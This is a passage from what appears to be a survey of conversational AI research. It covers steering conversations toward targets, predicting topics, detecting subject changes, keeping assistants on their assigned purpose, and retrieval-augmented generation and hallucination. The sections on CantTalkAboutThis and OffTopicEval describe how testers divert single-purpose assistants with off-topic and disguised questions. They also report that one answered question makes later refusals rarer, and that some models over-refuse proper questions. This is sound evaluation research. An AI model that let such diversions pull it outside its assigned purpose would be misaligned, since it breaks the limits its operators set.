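Most of the improvement comes from the hidden variable itself. Topic information adds a little on both measures, although on the subtitles the full model scores lower on BLEU than the version with topics only in the decoder. BLEU is weak evidence of relevance, and Xing and colleagues had refused to use it. The work is a two-page student abstract with no human ratings and no check that replies match the topic. "Controllable" in its title refers to the gate on z. The topic words come from the conversation, so a user cannot request a subject.

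### Steering towards a target

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation*, had a chatbot steer the conversation toward a target word, such as "e-books", that its human partner was not told. The conversation starts on a different topic, and the chatbot succeeds when either speaker mentions the target or a very similar word.

The chatbot has to change the subject smoothly and also reach the target, and these aims conflict. If someone says they went to a film and the target is "cat", the chatbot could immediately ask whether they like cats, which would reach the target in one turn but make the conversation strange. If it always gave the most natural reply, it might never get to cats.

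Tang and colleagues handled the two aims separately. A predictor trained on ordinary conversations estimates which keywords are likely to come up next. A fixed rule then keeps only the keywords that are closer in meaning to the target than the current keyword is. If the target is "dance" and the current keyword is "basketball" (similarity to the target 0.47), the rule keeps "party" (0.62) but removes "sport". The chatbot takes the most likely remaining keyword and looks for a suitable reply in a collection of existing ones.

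The simplest predictor uses pointwise mutual information, log[p(next | current) / p(next)], which compares how often a keyword follows the current one with how often it occurs overall. If "music" appears in 2% of turns but in 6% of those that follow "party", the value is log 3, or about 1.1. A second predictor is a neural network, and a third, the kernel method, learns from how similar the two keywords are in meaning.

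Tang and colleagues ran 500 simulated conversations of up to eight turns for each system. They then had people chat with each system 50 times and rate smoothness from 1 to 5.

| System | Reached target, simulated | Average turns | Reached target, with people | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 9.8% | 3.26 | 18% | 3.26 |
| Rule without a keyword predictor | 67.2% | 6.56 | 66% | 3.24 |
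| Mutual information | 47.4% | 5.12 | 52% | 3.00 |
| Neural network | 51.6% | 4.29 | 56% | 2.94 |
| Kernel method | 75.0% | 4.20 | 76% | 3.40 |

The kernel method scored best on both aims, so the averages do not show a simple trade-off. With only 50 conversations per system, its lead in smoothness could be chance. When people compared it directly with the version without a predictor, 34% preferred the kernel method, 26% preferred the other and 40% had no preference.

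Individual conversations show the conflict better. In one, the target was "listen" and the human had just said that they played a lot of sports. The chatbot replied, "Oh really? What kind of music? Listen to classical," which counts as a success. In another, the chatbot went from a greeting to chicken and rice, then to vegetarian restaurants and fries for its two dogs, and reached McDonald's in its fourth turn. The rule also forces the chatbot to move on every turn, so it can never stay with something its partner is enjoying, and the success rate doesn't reflect this drawback.

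*Dynamic Knowledge Routing Network For Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2020) kept the same definition of success and again described smoothness and reaching the target as competing goals. With a large language model, the designer can name the target in the prompt and let the model decide how to reach it. *ProactiveEval* (2025) tested how much naming the target helps by removing it. Scores for guiding the conversation fell from 8.92 to 7.98 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and from 8.15 to 6.05 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the smaller model depended more on being given a target.

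### Predicting the next topic

A longer conversation may pass through several topics, and a system can try to predict each one from those before it. Wen, Wei and Mao (2022) did this in *Sequential Topic Selection Model with Latent Variable for Topic-Grounded Dialogue*, using 10,000 conversations between people seeking recommendations and people giving them. Each conversation covers about eight of the dataset's 2,571 topics and follows a planned sequence towards a target.

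The model uses attention to weigh the earlier topics, drawing the attention scores from a probability distribution instead of fixing them. The centre of the distribution depends on the current sequence of topics. Its covariance, which describes how the scores vary together, depends partly on how often each pair of topics occurs together across all the training conversations. The distribution can also be skewed, depending on how each earlier topic relates to the latest one. Without the counts from other conversations, the model's first guess was correct 58.5% of the time, down from 62.1%.

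| Method | First guess correct, target given | First guess correct, no target |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues' kernel method | 4.2% | – |
| Best earlier system | 61.3% | 43.5% |
| Wen and colleagues' model | 62.1% | 44.9% |

Knowing the target adds about 17 percentage points, compared with about one for the new model. The target helps this much in conversations that someone planned around it, so a system without a target will probably do much worse. As with dialogue acts, some of the errors are harmless, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a conversation about films can turn just as naturally to music or to a friend.

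Better predictions hardly changed how people rated the replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, four people rated them 1.47 for informativeness and 1.41 for fluency, compared with 1.43 and 1.42 for the best earlier system.

### When the user changes the subject

People do not follow a chatbot's plan, so an assistant has to notice when they change the subject. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested this by joining the openings of unrelated conversations, so that they knew exactly where the subject changed. At each turn, a model had to detect whether the user was changing the subject and list the earlier turns that were still relevant, a list that should be empty when the subject changes.

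The table gives an F1 score for detecting changes, which combines the share of real changes the model detected with the share of its detections that were right. It also shows how often the model wrongly kept earlier turns after a change. The two sets of conversations are factual questions and casual chat.

| Model | F1, questions | F1, chat | Kept old turns, questions | Kept old turns, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
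| o3 | 0.973 | 0.763 | 0.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.703 | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 0.812 | 44.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 0.548 | 88.2% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o mini was the best of the ten models at detecting topic changes in casual chat, but after every change it listed old turns as relevant. Detecting a new topic and ignoring the old one are evidently separate skills. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation. A phrase announcing the change helped, raising Llama's F1 in casual chat from 0.548 to 0.774.

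These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Sinha and colleagues also scored only the labels and lists, so a model that kept an old turn on its list might still have written a sensible reply.

### Assistants with a boundary

A company that builds a banking assistant wants it to decline to follow the customer to a new subject. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions for 540 scenarios, such as booking a flight, and had a language model write two conversations for each. They then inserted user turns meant to divert the assistant. For example, after the assistant confirms a flight to Miami, the user might abruptly ask for a good book or, more subtly, ask about the best beaches near Miami.

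GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74.0% of the diversions that a language model had written, but only 52.5% of 100 written by human experts. The rate for Mixtral, an open model, dropped from 47.3% to 5.0%. The human diversions were closer in meaning to the turn before them, and more of them broke a rule about the order or tone of the conversation instead of leaving the subject. Nearly all the models also went off topic more often as conversations grew longer.

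After training on the synthetic conversations, one model deflected 74.7% of the human diversions, up from 10.1%, and still answered 99.5% of proper questions. The scoring searched for phrases such as "I am sorry", so a model that steered the customer back more gracefully could have counted as a failure. A travel company also might not want its assistant to refuse the question about beaches.

A year later, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *OffTopicEval*. They used detailed instructions to turn each model into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for scheduling medical appointments. In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 exam questions outside it, plus versions of the exam questions reworded to look like part of its job.

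| Model | Answered proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

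The best commercial models of 2025 kept to their purpose well, while most of the open models failed when off-topic questions were disguised. GPT-4o mini did well on refusals partly because it refused too often, rejecting more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Having a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect. It raised the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 81.9% to 99.5% in one Qwen-3 model and lowered it from 96.5% to 37.9% in another of similar size.

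Lei and colleagues combine the columns into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of proper questions answered and the average of the two refusal rates. GPT-5 has an average refusal rate of 80.9% and a score of 89.0. Adding a reminder after each user message to go back to the original instructions raised Llama 3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 79.9 to 71.4 because it then refused 43% of proper questions.

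Most of these tests used a single question, but Lei and colleagues tested whether answering one off-topic question makes a model more likely to answer others. They gave an assistant for staff questions a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then asked more. Afterwards, Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99.3% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. The answered question stays in the conversation and probably serves as an example for the model to follow, as earlier turns do in Retcon. Even a series of on-topic questions made four of five open models somewhat more likely to answer a later off-topic one.

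A model can also gradually stop following an instruction without anyone trying to divert it. *DIAL* (2026) describes a model trained to express a concept named at the start of its first reply. When the name appeared only there, the model stopped expressing the concept from the second turn onwards, even after training on longer conversations. Steering the model's activations at every token made the concept last longer. *Drift No More?* (2025), however, found that models' drift from the intended behaviour levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders could change the level at which it settled. Neither paper specifically tested assigned topics.

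A company can also check from outside the model whether replies stay on topic. In *Don't Shoot The Breeze*, Pi, Bagavan and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built at Amazon that estimates whether a reply still fits the conversation's original topic, however long the conversation is. This check suits an assistant with one purpose, but in a general assistant it would penalise a good reply to a user who had deliberately changed the subject.

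### On topic and still wrong

Suppose the tomato grower asks, "How often should I water them in July?" and the chatbot replies, "Tomatoes are such a rewarding plant to grow on a balcony." The reply is fluent, belongs to the right category, uses typical words and stays within the shop's boundary, but it ignores the question. "Once a month is plenty" answers the question and is just as much on topic, but following that advice would kill the plants.

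Published examples have the same problem. When someone told TA-Seq2Seq that there was some redness on their left cheek, it replied, "My skin is also very sensitive." Xing and colleagues present this as a well-targeted, informative reply. It is both compared with "me too", but it is also false, because the model has no skin.

Keeping a conversation on one subject can lead to slightly fewer false claims in later answers, but also fewer true ones. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) tested long factual answers at the end of conversations, then added unrelated material to the earlier turns. With this material added, the score for correct facts rose from 17.7% to 20.5%, and the score for hallucinations rose from 3.8% to 4.8%.

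Lei and colleagues also measured how the disguise affected accuracy. Five open models answered 81–85% of the original exam questions correctly, but only 67–71% when the same questions were reworded to look like banking enquiries. The rewording may have made some questions harder to read, but making them sound more like the assistant's assigned topic did not improve accuracy.

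## External knowledge: finding a passage and writing from it

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, also called weights, and can answer many questions from them alone. But the weights don't record where a fact came from, are unreliable on facts that were rare in the training text, and contain nothing about events after training ended.

The alternative, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is to put a passage into the model's input when it writes a reply. An engineer can then correct a fact by editing a document instead of retraining the model, and a user can check the reply against the passage. The drawback is that a program has to find the right passage first.

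### One question in three steps

Suppose the tomato grower comes back in August and asks a gardening assistant, "Why are they going black underneath?"

The first step is search. The message doesn't mention tomatoes, so a program uses the earlier turns to rewrite it as "Why are my tomatoes going black underneath?" and looks for matching articles. It finds one on blossom end rot, a dark patch on the fruit that often comes from irregular watering, and one on blight, an infection that spreads between plants. In the next step, selection, the program picks the article on blossom end rot. The model then writes, "That sounds like blossom end rot. Try to water them more regularly."

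| Step | What goes wrong | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The program searches for the original message and finds an article on baking trays | Scrub them with baking soda. |
| Selection | The program picks the article on blight | Pull up the plants before it spreads. |
| Writing | The model has the right article but reverses its advice | That's blossom end rot. Stop watering for a while. |

The grower will probably dismiss the baking soda reply, but the other two sound like sensible advice. The reply about blight even agrees with its source. Errors also add up. If each of the three steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

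### Restaurant tips for a Twitter chatbot

If a user mentioned plans to eat at a particular restaurant, a chatbot of the mid-2010s could wish them a great time but could not recommend a dish. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) drew such details from 1.1 million tips that customers had left on Foursquare, a site for reviewing local businesses. They trained their model on 23 million general Twitter conversations and about 1 million exchanges that mentioned one of the businesses.

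The program looks for a business's Twitter name in the message, fetches the tips about that business and keeps the ten whose wording is most similar to the message. It does not choose a single tip. The network turns the message into a list of numbers u and each tip i into two lists, mᵢ and cᵢ. It then computes

pᵢ = exp(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · mⱼ)

û = u + Σ pᵢcᵢ

The product u · mᵢ is large when the network rates the tip as relevant. If the only two tips had products of 2 and 0, their weights p would be 0.88 and 0.12. The network generates the reply from û, which combines the message with all the tips.

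Judges compared these replies with those of a model without tips, with seven judges for each pair. The two models' scores add up to 1. The model with tips scored 0.521 for informativeness, a small but statistically significant lead, and 0.505 for appropriateness, a lead that could be due to chance.

The drop in perplexity overstates how much the tips helped. Perplexity on conversations about businesses fell from 214.4 to 77.6, but a version of the model trained on the same conversations without any tips reached 82.5, so most of the drop came from the extra conversations. That version was no more informative than the original model, so the tips probably explain the gain in informativeness.

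Ghazvininejad and colleagues also trained a version to reproduce the tips. It was just as informative (0.522) but less appropriate than the model without tips (0.463). Another version, trained partly in this way, answered a wish for more vegetarian burgers with "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!", although J.Crew sells clothes. Because the tips are customers' opinions, a reply can also repeat one accurately and still be wrong.

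### An expert and a curious learner

Twitter doesn't record which source, if any, a person used for a reply. Dinan and colleagues collected this information in Wizard of Wikipedia by giving two crowdworkers different roles. The apprentice wants to explore a topic in depth. The wizard is the expert and can see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice can't.

One of the two speakers picks a topic from a list of 1,365, which includes commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Before each reply, the wizard sees the start of the topic's article and the opening paragraphs of seven articles that match the last two turns, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicks on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then writes a reply. The wizard is instructed to make the facts engaging instead of just repeating them.

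In one conversation, the apprentice is a lifeguard. The wizard picks a sentence about lifeguards in some areas also carrying out mountain rescues, mentions this, and asks whether it is part of the apprentice's job. Wizards chose a sentence for all but 6.2% of their turns, although they often added remarks that the sentence did not support.

The finished collection has 22,311 conversations of about nine turns each. Dinan and colleagues set aside two test sets of similar size, one on topics that also occur in the training conversations and one on 58 topics that do not. The second set tests whether a model can use passages about topics it was not trained to discuss.

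### How the model replaces the wizard

The model runs three searches, one for the topic and one for each of the last two turns. The search engine scores each article by the words it shares with the query. Words that few articles contain get more weight, so "Gouda" matters much more than "like".

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then turns the conversation and each sentence from the search into lists of numbers. It multiplies the conversation's list by each sentence's list and picks the sentence with the highest product. The part of the model that writes the reply receives this sentence and the conversation.

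Dinan and colleagues built two versions. One uses a single network to select and write, with the training loss

loss = (1 − λ) × word loss + λ × selection loss

The word loss is the usual loss for the human's reply, and the selection loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the sentence the human clicked. The weight λ balances the two losses. The other version trains separate networks for selecting a sentence and writing the reply. During part of its training, the writing network doesn't receive the chosen sentence, which prepares it for the selector's mistakes.

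Selection was hard. The table shows how often each method picked the wizard's sentence.

| Method | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Word overlap | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Transformer | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Transformer first trained on Reddit conversations | 24.5% | 23.7% |

Training the selector on Reddit made little difference on familiar topics but nearly doubled its accuracy on new ones. Without that training, the selector had apparently learned more about particular topics than about how a sentence fits a conversation.

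### The human's sentence and the model's choice

On new topics, as on familiar ones, the models had much higher word-overlap F1 scores with the human's sentence than with their own choice.

| Model | Human's sentence | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| One network for both jobs | 32.2 | 14.4 |
| Separate selector and writer | 28.0 | 17.3 |

The single network made better use of a good sentence than the separate networks did, but it was worse at finding one and picked the wizard's sentence only 14.3% of the time. On unfamiliar topics, a model without passages scored 14.0. The separate networks scored 3.3 points higher when they chose their own passages, compared with a gain of 1.1 points on familiar topics. Passages seem to help most on topics the model learned least about in training.

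On new topics, perplexity was 87.0 without passages. The model with separate networks reached 43.7 when it was given the sentence the human had chosen, but 84.8 when it chose the sentence itself, so nearly all of the benefit was lost.

### Well informed but less fun to talk to

People then chatted with the models for three to five turns and rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. Some models wrote their own replies, while others picked replies from the training conversations. The last column shows how many words a partner's messages shared with the start of the topic's Wikipedia article.

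| Partner | Rating, familiar topics | Rating, new topics | Wikipedia overlap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.13 | 4.34 | 10.6 |
| Picks a reply, no passages | 3.33 | 3.12 | 13.7 |
| Picks a reply, with passages | 3.43 | 3.14 | 16.3 |
| Writes a reply, no passages | 2.11 | 2.54 | 10.1 |
| Writes a reply, with passages | 2.92 | 2.93 | 26.2 |

Passages clearly improved the models that wrote their own replies, but for the models that picked existing replies, the difference could be due to chance. People liked the human partners best by a wide margin, even though these partners had no Wikipedia passages in this test and used few words from the articles. Many of the human partners used the topic only as an icebreaker.

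The writing model often wrote that it didn't know something and then gave a Wikipedia excerpt anyway. It also tended to state facts without inviting a reply. In a conversation about dairy farming, it wrote that it loved cow's milk "especially since the iphone is used in the iphone", then gave the iPhone's release date twice. The model that picked replies suggested Crete to someone planning a trip to Ireland. Ireland was a new topic, and this model could only reuse replies from the training conversations.

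### Searching all of Wikipedia

The Wizard of Wikipedia experiments measured how well people liked the model but not how often it made things up. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) measured how often a model made things up in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, using the same conversations and a more capable search system.

They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turns each passage into a list of numbers in advance, and another does the same for the conversation, so the program can quickly find the passages whose lists have the highest dot product with the conversation's. This can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Training the system to write also improves its search, because it raises the scores of passages that make the human's reply more probable. On new topics, this training increased how often the top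 five passages included the wizard's sentence, from 11.1% to 33.7% of cases.

The writing model was BART, the text-generation model that Liu and Kilicoglu also used. Shuster and colleagues tried several ways of combining the passages z. One, RAG-Sequence, computes the probability of the whole reply for each passage and then averages, weighting each passage by its search probability:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π p(yₖ | x, z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

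Another, RAG-Token, averages again at every word:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yₖ | x, z, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The order matters when passages disagree. Suppose a user asks where and in what year a footballer was born, and the search finds two players with the same name. One passage has a probability of 0.6 and gives "Lyon, 1977", while the other has a probability of 0.4 and gives "Paris, 1980". If the model always copies from a passage, RAG-Sequence assigns the false combination "Lyon, 1980" a probability of zero, because neither passage contains it. RAG-Token assigns it 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

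A third method, called Fusion-in-Decoder, lets the model read all the passages together while it writes.

To measure hallucination, researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each model on new topics. They saw the conversation, the human's reply and sentence, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They judged whether the reply was engaging, contained some correct information, and had anything factually wrong or mixed up. This measure counts false statements, so a true statement that no passage supports would not count as a hallucination.

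| Model | Passages | Hallucinated | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | None | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The drop in hallucination, from 68% to between 8% and 22%, is far too large to be chance. The judges could probably guess which replies came from BART alone, since those had no retrieved passage with them, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. For example, BART alone said that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams.

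Engagingness fell by 14 percentage points for RAG-Sequence, which is hard to dismiss even with 100 replies, although Shuster and colleagues describe the loss of engagingness as slight. A variant that handled each turn of the conversation separately was as engaging as BART alone (85.0%), but 21.0% of its replies contained hallucinations.

Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 25 also more than doubled Fusion-in-Decoder's hallucination rate. In a similar comparison, ordinary F1 rose slightly, from 22.0 to 22.7, so a developer relying on it would have chosen the worse setting. Shuster and colleagues therefore also measured how much each reply overlapped with the sentence the wizard had used. That score fell from 25.5 to 22.3, and across their models it tracked the hallucination judgements much more closely than ordinary F1 did.

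Even the best search missed the wizard's sentence about two times in three, yet more than 90% of the replies written from five passages contained correct knowledge. This is possible in casual conversation because many different facts about a footballer would make a good reply. Missing the right sentence matters more when a question has a single answer. It also matters that the passage is current. One model with retrieval called Henry the manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they wrote their paper.

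### Rationing Wikipedia for real users

*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that talked to owners of Amazon's Alexa speakers as part of a competition. Unlike crowdworkers, who will sit through a recital of facts because they are paid, these users could leave whenever they liked. The chatbot had about 1,000 conversations a day.

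The bot could discuss 171,961 Wikipedia subjects, but speech made it harder to find the right article. The speech recogniser might turn the film *Ford v Ferrari* into "four v ferrari", so the bot also searched for titles that sounded like the user's words. A language model prepared more natural names for the subjects to avoid odd phrases such as "can we talk about cat".

Chi and colleagues wanted the bot to be informative without overwhelming people. When a user brought up a subject, the bot first asked about their knowledge or experience of it. If the subject had come up only in passing, the bot offered a surprising fact or a short remark. If the user seemed interested, the bot then summarized one section of the article and checked whether they wanted more before moving on to another.

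A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each fact to make it sound conversational, and the program kept the one that shared the most words with the source. Another model wrote remarks by filling the gap in a handwritten template, using a few sentences from Wikipedia. One remark praised Keanu Reeves's acting in *The Matrix*, "especially their ability to freeze time". The template kept the sentence grammatical, but the model still confused the actor with his character.

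Chirpy Cardinal came second of nine bots, with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5. Chi and colleagues estimated how each part of the bot affected ratings and found that the Wikipedia part did well. This may be partly because users who reached it had found a favourite subject and were likely to be enjoying the chat already. Chi and colleagues did not compare the bot with a version that lacked Wikipedia, and the ratings did not measure whether the facts were right.

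Scripts built on Wikipedia data also did well. Conversations averaged 3.64 when a scripted part about food handled the second turn, and 3.49 when a neural model for free-form chat did. Users were not randomly assigned here either, but Chi and colleagues found the pattern convincing enough to open every conversation with a question about food.

### Assistants that search the web

Current assistants can search the web during a conversation and read whole pages, which makes simple factual questions much easier to answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search correctly answered 95.1% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test with short, undisputed answers. The paper introduces a harder test built from 950 questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too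 often*, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns.

Except in programming, the assistant had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then looked up the source, read its full text where necessary, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support it. On roughly 120 claims about research, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

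Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. The Decoder reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a better guide to how much search helps than to current error rates. The rates are also higher than they would be in everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose questions that depend on obscure details. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and without search a model has to recall its references from memory.

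Search helped models find a suitable source more than it helped them report it correctly. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper says the answers should not change over time. A user who checked only that the paper existed would miss this mistake. Hallucinations also became more common in later turns, as models built on their own earlier errors.

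### Search gets harder after the first question

The best evidence on search in long conversations comes from Katsis and colleagues' test of 110 conversations. For the opening question, the best search engine's top five results included 89% of the passages that annotators had marked as relevant. This share, called recall, was only 47% for later questions.

Some of the gap may exist because annotators began with prepared questions, some based on particular documents, which probably made the first search easier. But later questions are also harder to search for. After asking about the head of Apple, a user might just write "its address?" Searching with the whole conversation didn't solve this, because the engine kept returning the same passages. Searching with only the last message worked better, and having a language model rewrite that message as a complete question worked best.

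*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with 666 conversations, contains many more questions that make sense only with the earlier turns. Rewriting these questions raised recall from 39% to 52%, compared with a rise from 40% to 46% for questions that could stand alone. Overall, the best method found 49% of the relevant passages. It did worst on bank websites, at 32%, partly because different banks have very similar pages about accounts and credit cards, which could easily lead an assistant to quote the wrong bank's terms.

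Recall does not directly show how often a search finds enough to answer the question, because when three passages are relevant, an answer may need only one of them or all three. The figures may also overstate how well the best engine, Elser, performs, because the annotators used it to find passages and may have missed relevant ones that it didn't return.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

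If the search fails or the documents don't cover the question, the model can say so or answer from its weights. Katsis and colleagues told models to say when they couldn't find an answer in the documents. For unanswerable questions, the scoring gave full marks for saying so and none for answering, even if the answer was true. This rule makes sense for a bank's assistant, but a user with a general question might prefer an answer from the weights, clearly labelled as such.

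All nine models, including GPT-4o, had trouble declining to answer when the passages didn't contain the answer. Two smaller Llama models scored better on these unanswerable questions, but only because they also declined many questions that the passages did answer.

A year later, Rosenthal and colleagues found clear progress in some models. DeepSeek-V3 and two open models from OpenAI often replied "I don't know" when that was the right response. Most of the other models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The test covered only open models, so it does not show how the strongest commercial assistants behave.

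Better search alone does not solve this problem. SemEval, a yearly competition for language technology, based one of its 2026 tasks on these conversations. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that came second of 38 at finding passages. It rewrote each question, searched, and had a language model reorder the results using the whole conversation. But it came 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the parts that scored written answers, mainly because it had no way to handle unanswerable questions.

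*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the system that won the part of the task where the organisers supplied the relevant passages. For each question, seven language models wrote answers using two different prompts, and GPT-4o-mini chose the best one. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. It also beat each of the seven models working alone, so no single model wrote the best answer every time, even with the right passages.

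A user's question can be ambiguous even when the passages are fine. For example, a user might ask about a fast-food chain without making clear which one. The prompt in Rosenthal and colleagues' test told models to ask for more information when this happened, but they usually picked a plausible meaning and answered that. The annotators' preferred reply depended on the number of possible meanings. With two or three, it briefly answered each one. With about four to eight, it only listed them, and with more it asked the user what they had in mind.

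## Combining knowledge with key phrases, topics and dialogue acts

Even with the right passage, a model has to select a fact and work it into the conversation. Without guidance, it may write a reply so general that it hardly uses the passage. Wu and colleagues proposed adding a key phrase to direct the model to one part of the passage. The model still needs the passage, because it may make up facts if it has to build a reply around the phrase alone.

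Suppose the tomato grower wants something interesting to tell the neighbours. The passage is "The tomato reached Europe in the 16th century. Many people there thought it was poisonous and grew it as an ornamental plant", and the key phrase is "ornamental plant". Here are three invented replies.

| Input | Reply |
|---|---|
| Passage | Tomatoes have a fascinating history. |
| Key phrase | The ancient Romans grew them as an ornamental plant. |
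| Both | Many Europeans first grew them as an ornamental plant, because they thought the fruit was poisonous. |

The first reply is true but vague. The second is specific but false, since ancient Rome had no tomatoes.

### Writing from phrases and source sentences

Wu and colleagues had a writing assistant in mind as one use. A person types a keyword or two, and the program drafts a reply for them to send. In a fully automatic version, the program chooses the keywords itself.

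Wu and colleagues trained the model on Reddit discussions of web pages, including news stories and Wikipedia articles. Liu and Kilicoglu later described the source only as Wikipedia, omitting the other pages. The discussions had no marked key phrases, so Wu and colleagues used "oracle" phrases, which appeared in both the human reply and the web page, in place of a user's requests. They excluded phrases that had already come up in the conversation and kept only replies with at least one remaining phrase, which left about 390,000 replies for training.

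Crowdworkers checked the simulated requests by rating how central the phrases were to 2,000 of the replies, on a scale from 1 to 6 with 4 as neutral. Only 67.4% scored above 4, so about a third of the phrases were a poor guide to what the person had wanted to say.

The program also uses the phrases to search the page. It gives the model only the sentences that contain at least one of them, about four on average.

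### Blocking links between unrelated text

A transformer processes each word of its input using information from the words before it. When the input contains several source sentences and phrases, many of these links connect unrelated text. Wu and colleagues removed such links with a method they call inductive attention.

Suppose sentence A contains only phrase 1, and sentence B contains only phrase 2. In the table below, a 1 means that words in the row can draw on words in the column. Within a single piece of text, each word can still draw only on itself and the words before it.

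| | Conversation | Sentence A | Sentence B | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary model's attention mask has a 1 in every cell on or below the diagonal. Inductive attention changes four of these to 0, which blocks attention between the two sentences, between the two phrases, and between each phrase and the sentence that doesn't contain it, while the reply can still attend to everything before it.

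The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(M ∘ QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ holds a relevance score for every pair of words, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word, and M is the table above, written out word by word. The softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and V holds the information to average. As written, the formula gives a blocked link a score of 0, which the softmax would still turn into a positive weight, so programs normally use a very large negative score instead. If a word in phrase 1 had equal scores for one word in sentence A and one in sentence B, blocking the link to sentence B would change the weights from 0.5 each to 1 for the word in A and 0 for the word in B.

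The mask made little difference, perhaps because the test examples had only 1.4 phrases on average. Judges preferred the masked model's replies for relevance by 38.1% to 33.3%, but the two models were nearly equal on consistency with the source (28.1% to 27.6%). When there is just one phrase, every sentence the model receives contains it, so the mask only separates the sentences from each other.

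### What the phrase and the passage each add

| Input | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.55% |
| Conversation and web page | 0.67% |
| Conversation and sentences containing the phrases | 1.58% |
| Conversation and phrases | 2.65% |
| Conversation, phrases and those sentences | 3.22% |

The key phrases come from the reference reply, so models that receive them have an advantage on BLEU. Results with the web page were also worse than they might have been, because the page was too long for the model, which received only a random selection of its sentences.

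Human judgments are better evidence that adding a passage to a phrase improves replies. Judges preferred the masked model, which received phrases and source sentences, to a model that received only the phrases, by 42.1% to 34.4% for relevance and 37.6% to 31.0% for consistency with the source. Both models received the same phrases, so the leak from the reference reply can't explain the difference.

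How the model receives the phrases also matters. Wu and colleagues tried a search method that forces the phrases into the reply as the model writes, without training the model to use them. Judges found replies from the model trained to use the phrases more relevant in 69.8% of comparisons, and replies from the search method more relevant in 16.1%.

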